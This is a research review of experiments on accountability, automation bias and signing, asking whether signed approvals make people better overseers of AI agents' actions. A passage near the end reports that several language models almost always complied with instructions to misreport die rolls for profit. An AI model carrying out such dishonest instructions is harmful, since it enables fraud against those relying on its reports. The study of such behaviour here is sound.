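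Some experiments on accountability measure only this reluctance. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, gave 73 Jewish-Israeli students eight descriptions of possible terror attacks and asked whether the person described should be shot. Some students expected to explain their decisions to another researcher, and the rest were told they would stay anonymous. Those who expected to explain themselves chose to shoot in about one fewer case. The effect was concentrated among students who had expected to feel little shame if civilians were harmed. Only one of the eight descriptions was of a clear attacker, so the results are evidence that accountability made people more cautious about shooting, but they provide little evidence about whether it made them better at recognizing an attacker.

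### Who will ask for an explanation

Expecting to have to explain a decision can change how people think, apart from any concern about punishment. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) reviews 266 experiments and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions, but warns that the results don't always carry over to public administration. Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability at work, lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the harms.

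In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock tried to work out when accountability reduces bias, worsens it or has no effect. Tetlock later told Julie Beck, for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They must also respect the audience, not know its views, and not be under pressure to justify something they have already said or done. Beck adds from the review that it helps if the audience is well informed and wants accuracy. If people think an audience has no right to influence them, they may defend their views more stubbornly or stop trying. Overall, Tetlock judged that most forms of accountability don't improve decisions.

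Much of this account rests on an experiment that happened to involve signatures. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously under a five-digit code. The others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with a partner who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and others afterwards.

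In one experiment, the accountable participants expected a conversation with a partner and signed their names. The experimenters told them that signing would help to match them with partners, but really wanted to strengthen their sense of personal responsibility. Participants who knew their partner's politics moved their stated opinions towards their partner's. Those who didn't know, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Once people had committed themselves, they spent more of their effort on defending what they had said. Because the participants who signed also expected a conversation, the experiment can't show whether the signature made any difference.

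The results suggest why the same signing system might work differently in two offices. An employee whose manager wants the queue cleared by lunch knows that approving every request will please the manager, while one whose security team distrusts AI agents knows that refusing every request will please the team. Either employee can do this without reading the requests.

Commitment could be a particular problem with mandates. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, where decision-makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board put the most additional resources into a failing policy. Someone who signs a generous mandate and then sees the agent spending oddly may likewise find reasons to leave the limits alone rather than admit they were too wide.

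Accountability also can't supply missing information. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) notes that accountability reduces bias only if people feel accountable before the task, and only if the bias comes from neglecting available cues or not paying attention to how they are deciding. Accountability might therefore help an approver who would otherwise overlook a wrong account number, but it would do little for one whose screen shows only "python3 setup.py".

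### Answering for the procedure or the result

People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). For example, someone who approves an invoice might have to explain what they compared it with, or might face questions only if the money went to a thief.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that it has made people search more thoroughly for information, judge probabilities better and put less additional money into failing projects. One explanation is that people feel safer, and think more flexibly, when a defensible procedure will protect them from blame for bad luck. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (2015) describes a study by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for others,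 and outcome accountability led to more self-serving choices and process accountability to fewer.

But participants in most of these experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of. They had to decide in a way that almost anyone could accept, which encouraged thorough thinking. Employees usually do know the approved procedure, and Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability may then encourage them to conform to it, even if it is poor. They add that the wording of the demand may matter, since "help us to understand" implies more respect than "justify".

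*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for process over ten months in a forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants. All of them received the same training and answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group was held accountable only for accuracy, another for its process, and a third for both. Half of the process group's score came from counts of activity, such as how often people updated forecasts, cited links and opened news stories, and the other half came from ratings of their written reasoning.

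The outcome group's combined forecasts scored 0.28, the mixed group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The process group was better at writing explanations that helped others forecast. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but it was recruited separately and wasn't well matched with the rest.

The advantage of outcome accountability may not carry over to approving an agent's actions. The forecasters learned how every question turned out and could adjust. Someone who approves payments might see one bad result in 1,000, and might never learn which of the payments they refused were harmless. On some tasks, neither kind of accountability helps. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that neither kind reduced people's tendency to let their own interests bias their judgments of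 others' moral character.

### What a signed log supplies

A signed log best meets the condition about timing, because the approver signs before the action and can know that someone may ask about it later. The log can't supply a respected, well-informed audience whose views the signer doesn't know, and if nobody ever reads it, the signer has no audience. Unclear duties make the problem worse. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) argues that people feel less answerable when they can say that "the policy did not say who checks it".

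Companies may well open the log only after something has gone wrong. The signer then has to answer for a bad outcome when they can no longer change the decision and have a strong incentive to defend it. They will probably never have to answer for refusing a useful action, so they also have an incentive to withhold approval. Racioppi's proxy logs every decision, so a reviewer could at least examine refusals as well as approvals.

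A company could instead question signers about a random sample of decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. Let a be the chance of such a review and f the cost to a signer who can't explain the decision. If inspecting a request always allows the signer to explain it, they will inspect when

p · d · q · L + a · f > c

If one request in 100 is reviewed and the penalty is worth $300, the second term adds $3. An inspection that costs $2 is then worth $3.45 to the signer, even if only one request in 10,000 is harmful. Attribution makes these reviews possible, but the reviews now provide most of the incentive.

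To encourage self-criticism, the reviewer should not reveal whether they would have approved the request. They should also ask for a detail the signer could know only by looking, such as which purchase order matched the invoice, because someone who signed without reading can usually think of a good reason for approving afterwards.

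## Experiments on accountability and automation bias

To measure automation bias, experimenters usually give people an aid that is right most of the time and make it wrong in a few known places. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes one such experiment, in which 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed an instruction for each. The experimenters told this half that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

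The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain these errors, because students underestimated how often it announced events. They guessed about 81%, and the true figure was 94%. They responded correctly to about 89 events with the aid and 84 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. Many employers would accept that exchange for routine work, but it is a poor result for someone whose job is to catch the failures, such as a person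 who signs an agent's payments.

Professionals make the same errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on medical diagnosis, reports that a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Sánchez cautions that AI systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than the suggestions in this experiment, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients, so the figures don't show how large the effect is in real screening.

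An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, they found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. When a payment needs two approvals, a mistaken first approval could mislead the second approver in the same way, because they may treat the first signature as expert advice.

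### Answering for one's performance

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, again using simulated flights. Participants whom the experimenters held responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, checked the aid more and made better decisions, according to *Check the box!* (2023), a later study of AI in recruitment. Wilkins (2019) adds in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that accountable participants missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

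This is the most encouraging result for supporters of signed authorizations. The participants had to answer for accuracy, which is what a company wants from a signer. They also knew this before they began, which is one of the conditions Lerner and Tetlock had identified. But Wilkins notes that researchers in the earlier experiments acted as authority figures and stayed nearby, which probably made people more compliant. An employee approving payments alone at a desk would feel less of this pressure. On the other hand, most people in a laboratory expect somebody to evaluate them whatever the instructions say, which makes the unaccountable group more careful and hides part of the effect.

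The results with airline pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had pilots of highly computerized aircraft fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. The experimenters imposed extra accountability on some of the pilots, but this made no significant difference to their performance. When the team then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also reported less bias among people who felt accountable.

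The finding about feelings is only a correlation, because experimenters can't assign people to feel accountable the way they can assign instructions. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, in which case persuading a careless pilot to feel accountable might change nothing. Pilots who have just flown carefully may also be more willing to say they felt accountable. The team made this comparison after the fact, so the pattern is more likely to be a coincidence than if they had predicted it, because researchers who divide a small group in enough ways will eventually find a difference that seems to matter.

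The results may differ because airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator for every flight, so an experimenter's request adds little. If so, signatures would make the most difference to people who don't expect anyone to ask about their approvals, and little difference to a finance team that already faces regular audits. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) examines whether accountability matters more when a decision aid is less reliable. Shah and Bliss had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. Shah and Bliss conclude that accountability may offset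 the harm from an unreliable aid.

With only 52 people in four groups, a difference can disappear by chance. It would also disappear if accountability made people worse at using the better aid. People using an aid that is wrong in two cases out of five are also constantly reminded to check it, unlike a signer whose agent rarely makes a mistake.

### Changing behaviour without improving the result

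Wilkins tested whether accountability would still work without an authority figure in the room. Forty people each ran a simulated hospital while a computer agent ran another, and they could give the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half read in their training slides that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. The rest heard that a hard drive had failed and that nobody was collecting data.

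| Average per participant | Expected an interview | Thought nobody was recording |
|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated in the agent's hospital | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in the participant's hospital | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in both | 137.6 | 135.8 |

In an experiment León, Chiou and Wilkins later published in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, participants who expected an interview shared more, and their own hospitals treated fewer patients. The small difference in the combined total of patients treated was not statistically significant. Participants who expected an interview didn't report feeling better prepared to justify their decisions. They may have guessed that an interviewer would approve of sharing.

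The agent in this game never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether accountability helps people catch errors. It also compared expecting an interview to having no record at all, a much bigger difference than the one between a logged click and a signature.

### Telling people they are responsible

A company that introduces signatures will probably state on the approval screen that the signer is responsible. *Check the box!* tested something similar. Ninety-three people, most of them students, played recruiters and chose five out of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third applicant because it didn't recognize their degree. Participants could discover these errors only by opening each applicant's page.

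One group read that data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. A second group read that similar systems had made errors, so they should check all the relevant information. A control group read only a description of the dashboard.

The first group agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (an average of 3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the software's records of their clicks, page visits and time showed no significant increase in checking. Signers surveyed by their company might therefore say that signing had made them more careful when their behaviour had hardly changed.

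The warning about errors increased checking on some measures. For the first job, people who had read it opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed applicant pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. They rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7, but didn't choose significantly more of the suitable applicants. The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, because every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

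The experiment also does not establish that warnings work better than responsibility notices. For the first job, the responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from four fewer to eight more. The warning's effect, about seven more pages, falls within that range. With roughly 30 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a useful effect of the responsibility notice.

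Both notices included an instruction to verify the ratings, but the reasons differed. The warning made errors seem more likely (a higher p in the earlier calculation), while the responsibility notice made it seem more likely that participants would have to answer for them (a higher q). People may find the warning's reason more persuasive because it leads them to expect errors.

### How far warnings help

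*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings. In the first, 175 students classified images of tissue from fictitious patients by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same 40/60 mixture of dark and light cells. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure.

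Students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors on the misleading images than students given no figure, but the difference was significant only in the later part of the AI-assisted task. By then, the students given no figure had begun to follow the AI more often. The results for "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives better support for warning people than for choosing one wording over the other.

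The students with no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of any group's to the true rate of 17%, yet they had followed the most bad advice. Skitka's students had also known that their aid was fallible. People who know an aid's general error rate still don't know which recommendation is wrong, and they may not use what they know unless something reminds them of it.

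A more general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. None of the participants had to answer to anyone for their decisions. The main measure in the first experiment covered only images on which the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show whether people were more careful or only more reluctant to accept the AI's answers.

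Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received AI suggestions with serious errors planted in half the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the physicians who received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

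The kind of instruction may matter more than its length. *Check the box!* describes another flight experiment by Skitka's group, in which people who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the aid did better than those who were simply prompted to verify it. The same experiment found that two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which is a reason for companies to be cautious about relying on a second signature. In other studies, people who experienced an aid's failures during training checked it more afterwards. *Check the box!* suggests deliberately adding errors to the system and pointing out any that users miss. For payments, that could mean occasionally sending a signer a fake invoice.

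Even a well-trained signer has limited attention. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Skitka's students had to keep steering while they watched the gauges. Many people will approve agents' requests in between other work, and signing doesn't reduce that workload.

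### Paying people to be accurate

In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Some could earn a bonus for high accuracy, which gave them a stake in being right. Some had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error.

The bonus had no meaningful effect. Having to type a correction made people flag fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. Whether the AI's first few answers were right made little difference. The strongest predictor of performance was people's attitude towards AI before the experiment. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply flagging everything.

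This result weakens the assumption that people will check well once they have something to gain from it. Someone may be willing to check and still miss the error, or may think they are already checking carefully enough. The result doesn't show that accountability would fail, though, because a bonus rewards accuracy, whereas accountability usually threatens a penalty or an awkward conversation.

The typing requirement is more directly relevant to approval screens. If approving takes one tap and refusing requires a written explanation, people will probably approve more bad requests. A signature instead adds a little effort to approving, which might lead people to refuse more requests without checking them any better.

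### Answering for forecasts over ten months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, which is too short to show what happens once accountability becomes routine. Chang and colleagues' forecasting tournament lasted ten months. Its participants had no automated aid, but they repeatedly had to decide how much effort to spend checking information. As the previous section described, participants accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their process, and both groups did better than a separately recruited group with no accountability.

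That last comparison may not isolate the effect of accountability, because the group without accountability also received no training and no feedback on its forecasts. The lack of training probably doesn't explain its poor results. In another comparison, untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.27 and trained ones 0.28, where lower is better. But forecasters who were accountable for accuracy also received a score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. Some of their advantage over the group without accountability may come from learning from those scores rather than from having to answer to anyone.

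The comparison between accountability for accuracy and for process is stronger, because Chang and colleagues assigned people to those groups at random. The advantage of accountability for accuracy grew with time, though more clearly as each question neared resolution than between early and late questions. This suggests that forecasters held accountable for accuracy responded faster to new information about a question, but it is weaker evidence that they steadily improved at forecasting. The researchers acknowledge that they could try only one version of each system, and that better guidelines might have helped the process group.

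A company could copy only the tournament's feedback, by regularly telling signers which of their approvals turned out badly and which of their refusals blocked legitimate work.

### How these treatments differ from a signature

In most of these experiments, people learned at the start that they would have to answer for the whole session, and the person who would question them was often close by. A signature comes at the end of each decision, when the signer may already have made up their mind. Signing is also repeated with each request and may soon become a habit. Unlike the participants, who were told to expect questions, a signer can't tell from the signature alone whether anybody will ask for an explanation.

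Signatures may also have more serious consequences than these experiments did. A student who performs badly in a flight simulator risks some embarrassment, while an employee who signs a fraudulent payment could lose their job. The higher stakes could make people more careful than any of the experiments did, or could only make them refuse more often and make more excuses.

The favourable results apply most directly to a company that both records approvals and questions people about them. None of these results isolates the effect of the signature.

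| Experiment | Who was accountable | For what | To whom | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Participants in a flight simulation | Overall performance or accuracy | A researcher acting as an authority figure | More checking and fewer errors |
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | Their performance in simulated flights | The experimenters | No significant effect, though pilots who felt accountable checked more |
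| Shah and Bliss | Students in a combat simulation | Their performance in identifying targets | A researcher acting as an authority figure | The extra errors with a worse aid disappeared |
| Wilkins | People sharing staff with a computer agent | Their strategies | An expert interviewer | More sharing, with no significant change in the combined result |
| *Check the box!* | People choosing job applicants | The selection and their reasons | The experimenters, in questions afterwards | No significant change in checking or correct choices |
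| *Bias in the Loop* | Nobody, but some could earn a bonus | Accuracy in checking an AI's figures | Nobody | No meaningful effect from the bonus |
| Chang and colleagues | Forecasters, without an automated aid | Accuracy, process or both | The tournament's organizers, with other forecasters rating their explanations | Accountability for accuracy produced better forecasts than accountability for process |

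## Experiments on the act of signing

Most experiments on signatures measure honesty. The experimenter gives people a chance to earn a little more by lying, has some of them sign a statement, and counts the lies. Someone reporting a die roll already knows the true answer, but someone approving an AI agent's payment usually has to find out whether it is right. A signature could therefore make people more truthful without making them better at spotting a bad invoice. The honesty experiments are still useful because some of them change only the signature and keep the rest of the task the same.

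### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known claim about signatures was that people are more truthful if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Shu, Mazar and colleagues made this claim in 2012, reasoning that signing first would make people think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat. They reported two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 26,098 miles on average, compared with 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom.

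Governments tried to put the idea into practice. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) report in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* that one local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time on moving the signature. Their team, which included all five of the original researchers, ran six new experiments with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing at the top. The last, with 1,235 people, closely repeated the first laboratory experiment from 2012, in which signing at the top had lowered people's reported scores by about one standard deviation. In the new experiments, the difference was never more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

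The team also found in the insurance data that, before anyone signed the form, customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had about 15,300 more miles on their odometers than the other group. Random assignment of more than 13,000 people should not produce such a gap. In 2021, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published evidence of fraud in the field experiment, and the journal retracted the paper that September, as Many Co-Authors (2023) records.

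These failures refute a claim about where people sign. Kristal and colleagues say they don't have enough evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing at all. Designers of approval screens therefore have no reason to expect a gain from moving the signature box above the payment details, but whether including the box helps is still an open question.

### Signing compared with not signing

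In *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether signing a commitment makes people more truthful. At the start of the session, some participants signed a statement acknowledging the principles of ethical behaviour. Others signed a promise to follow the rules, with a warning that offenders could lose their place in future experiments. The rest signed nothing. A computer then drew a number from one to six and asked each participant to report it. Reporting a five earned €5, and any other number earned nothing.

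Among the 691 people who did not draw a five, 32.5% of those who had signed nothing lied, compared with 31.1% of those who had signed the ethical statement and 31.3% of those who had signed the promise. Signing made no significant difference either in the laboratory, where people signed on paper, or online, where they typed their names.

Combining the two signing groups gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points less cheating to 6 points more, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Participants completed a 15-minute survey about inheritance tax between signing and reporting their number, which may have weakened any effect.

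Smaller experiments have given mixed results. Cagala and colleagues mention one in which 29 people who signed an honesty statement reported lower numbers than 39 who didn't. They also mention one with 60 people in each group, in which a signed oath had no effect.

A signature usually comes with a promise, and any effect may come from the promise rather than the signature. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) varied the two separately. Participants searched grids of numbers for a pair that added up to ten and earned a bonus for every grid they said they had solved. Some first promised to claim a solution only after "verifying carefully" that they had found one.

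In one experiment, 1,498 people were asked to solve grids, half of which had no solution. People who only read and agreed to the promise claimed 23% fewer solutions than people who made no promise. Those who also signed their name claimed 20% fewer. The promise seems to have reduced cheating, but adding a signature did not reduce it further.

An earlier experiment by the same team looks more favourable to signatures, since people who signed the promise with a first name or initials over-reported 28% less. But no group only read and agreed to the promise, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from signing. For ethical reasons, the experimenters never asked for full names, so the signatures didn't expose anyone to consequences. Two of the researchers, Mazar and Ariely, had also worked on the retracted 2012 paper. The team registered the new experiments in advance and made the data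 available.

### Handwritten and electronic signatures

People will rarely sign authorizations for AI agents by hand. Chou (2015), in *What's in a name? The toll e-signatures take on individual honesty*, argues that common electronic signatures discourage cheating less than handwritten ones do. Chou suggests this is because they evoke a weaker "self-presence", meaning that people feel little connection to a ticked box or a typed name, while they see their handwritten signature as part of themselves.

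Chou tested this in seven studies, and Brandknew's *Is Your E-Signature Making You A Liar?* describes the results in detail. In the online studies, people "handwrote" their signatures with a mouse.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | Report the sum of two rolls of a 12-sided die | Average of about 15 with a typed name and 13 with a handwritten signature; honest reports should average 13 |
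| 2 | 73 | Mark their own maths test | 18% cheated with a typed name, 15% with no signature and none with a handwritten one |
| 3 | 112 | Report how many anagrams they solved | Less cheating with a handwritten signature than with a PIN |
| 4 | 270 | Report the results of 20 coin flips | 59% heads with a PIN, 55% with a ticked box and 54% with a typed name; no significant difference from 50% with a handwritten signature |
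| 5 | 312 | Report their own reading times | 58% cheated with a handwritten signature and between 70% and 80% with the electronic ones |
| 6a | 285 | Rate how well a signature represented them | 3.4 for handwriting, 2.5 for a ticked box, 2.3 for a self-chosen PIN, 2.2 for a typed name and 1.8 for a computer-generated PIN |
| 6b | 118 | Solve maths problems after signing by hand | 64% copied a wrong answer that flashed up if told that handwritten signatures mean little today, and 45% if told that they still mean a lot |

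Some of these differences are small. In the coin-flip study, typing a name led people to report less than one extra head in 20 flips. If the groups in the second study were equal in size, each had about 24 people, so 18% would be only about four cheaters.

The dice study also does not clearly show that typed signatures lead to more dishonesty than handwritten ones. Only the typed signers reported significantly more than the honest average. But on the figures Macmillan gives in a textbook exercise, the difference between the two groups is about 0.45 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. However, Chou combined all the studies with five unreported ones and found the overall pattern reliable.

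Among the electronic signatures tested, a PIN that people chose because it meant something to them reduced cheating, while a birthday PIN had little effect and a computer-generated PIN had almost none, according to the University of Virginia's account of the research (2015). In the reading-time study, people who chose their own PIN cheated 9.1% less often than those who used the other electronic signatures.

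The university describes the meaningful PIN as almost as powerful as a handwritten signature, because the difference between 69.8% and 58% wasn't statistically significant. But with roughly 60 people in each group, handwriting could still have a large advantage. Self-presence doesn't explain the PIN's success well, since people saw slightly less of themselves in a PIN they had chosen than in a ticked box.

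Nobody appears to have repeated Chou's studies directly. The closest attempt is *Digital signatures* (Koning, Junger and van Hoof, 2020), which reports two experiments on digital signatures, including some new types. None of the signatures made people more honest. Kristal and colleagues used the same dice task with 444 people, some reporting on paper and some on a computer, and found similar, fairly low levels of cheating in every condition. Their study tested where people sign, so it is only indirect evidence against Chou.

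Cagala's laboratory experiment is a more serious challenge, because people who signed on paper lied about as often as people who signed nothing. Signing by hand may have a small effect in some settings, but these results give companies little reason to add a box for drawing a signature with a finger.

### Naming people and making them sign

Approval software usually records who clicked the button, even without a signature, so the most useful experiment would compare people who are only named with people who are named and also have to sign.

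*The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (Blay, Gooden and colleagues, 2019) tested naming and signing requirements in a simulated market. The US regulator had considered making audit partners sign the report before it adopted its rule on naming them. People playing auditors decided whether to report truthfully. Some faced neither requirement, some had their names disclosed, and some were both named and required to sign. Naming reduced misreporting, and adding the signature reduced it further.

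*Audit reporting standards data from experimental markets* describes later sessions with a similar design, run with students on networked computers at Florida State University. Each student kept one randomly assigned role throughout, and the experimenters disclosed the auditors' real names. The stakes in such markets are small. *Experimental Examination of Audit Reporting Standards Data* reports that the penalty for misreporting rose from $0.05 to $0.25 for one set of sessions.

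This is the best evidence that signing can have an effect beyond that of being named, but it is fragile. Blay and colleagues found this additional effect in a regression, a statistical analysis that accounts for several factors at once. An earlier conference version, *The Effect of Auditor Identity Disclosure on Audit Quality*, reported that naming auditors reduced misreporting only if they also had to sign. Both versions favour signatures, but they differ on whether naming works alone. Another team would need to repeat the experiment before a company could rely on the result.

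The effects came mainly from people who had scored higher on sensitivity to social norms in a personality questionnaire beforehand. A signature may therefore have the least effect on the people a company most wants to influence. The effect also depends on which norm people follow. Signing may remind auditors that they are supposed to report honestly, but in an office where everyone approves requests within seconds, an employee who is sensitive to norms might sign just as quickly.

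The people playing auditors in Blay's experiment were choosing whether to report something false, so the experiment doesn't show whether signing would have made them look harder for a mistake they didn't know about.

### What the signer promises

The wording of a commitment can matter more than the act of making it. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US, who then played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. The researchers included Chou, as well as Glogowsky and Schudy from Cagala's team, whose earlier experiments had produced conflicting results.

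Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and neither experts nor the public predicted which oaths would work best, so a company can't assume that the solemn sentence above its signature box will work. The experiment compared oaths with no oath, so it doesn't show whether signing an oath has any effect beyond reading or typing it.

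Other research suggests wording that might help. *Honesty Nudges*, a working paper on an online game, reports that reminding people of the right thing to do made them more honest. The effect in the experiments was stronger when people also learned that someone could assess their dishonesty. The timing of the reminder made little difference, which is consistent with the failure of signing at the top to increase honesty.

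Threats may help outside the laboratory too. Peer and colleagues describe a year-long trial in which the UK tax authority added a declaration to the start of its online VAT return. The tax authority attributed £200 million of extra revenue to the declaration. Because the declaration mentioned financial penalties and prosecution, businesses may have been responding more to the threat than to the promise.

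Peer and colleagues also suggest that some earlier pledges failed because they were vague. In one of Kristal's statements, people certified that their information was "valid", whereas Peer's promise specified exactly what to verify before claiming a solution.

If signing discourages lying, it could also encourage checking, provided the signed statement says what the approver checked. An approver can honestly sign "I approve this payment" without having looked at it, but they can't honestly sign "I compared the account number with the purchase order" without making the comparison. This is an inference from the honesty experiments, and it could fail if people came to treat the longer statement as another formality.

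### Vague instructions as cover

A principal can also use an AI agent to avoid lying personally. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which about 1,400 people could earn one cent for each point reported on ten die rolls. About 95% of those who had to report the rolls themselves did so honestly. Others had software report the rolls, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

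| How people instructed the software | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the software to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is two, report six". With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the software to work out what to misreport. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest and plausibly deny that they meant to cheat.

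None of these participants signed anything, so any conclusion about signatures is an inference. Signing an explicit rule that produces a lie would link the principal to that lie, which might make it harder to use delegation to avoid blame. A principal who signed "maximize profit" could still avoid blame, because the record would contain nothing dishonest. The benefit of signing would therefore depend on whether the system forced people to be specific. A signed mandate with a vague goal might even help a dishonest principal by showing that they never asked for fraud.

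Specific instructions also didn't restore honesty completely. About a quarter of the people who had to write rules still cheated, compared with about 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves.

Letting people give vague instructions doesn't always produce results as extreme as the dial's. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a human or an AI model. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating, similar to the share among people who wrote rules. Such requests were not significantly more common in instructions to the AI than in instructions to the human.

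However, the human agents often refused when told to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the result shows why a principal's instructions may need more scrutiny when an AI carries them out instead of a human employee.

Approving each action separately could also make it harder for principals to deny knowing that a report was false, because they would see "report six" beside a roll of two before the report went out. A principal who wanted the money might avoid reading the screen. The signature would then show that they approved a false report, but they could still claim they hadn't noticed it was false.

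### Signing and paying attention

Two experiments come closer to measuring care. *Think Twice Before You Sign!*, a conference abstract by Leszczynska, describes a laboratory comparison of four ways to conclude a contract: clicking "OK", typing a name, entering a PIN and signing by hand. Participants made trade-offs over time, such as choosing between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Those who clicked or typed their names chose more impulsively than those who signed by hand, while those who entered a PIN did not differ from those who signed by hand.

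The PIN stood in for a qualified electronic signature, which has strong legal standing in Europe, so this is the most encouraging result for people who sign with a phone or a security key. It suggests that an extra step can slow people down enough to reconsider what they want. But someone can think carefully about whether they want to pay a printing company and still not notice that it has billed them twice.

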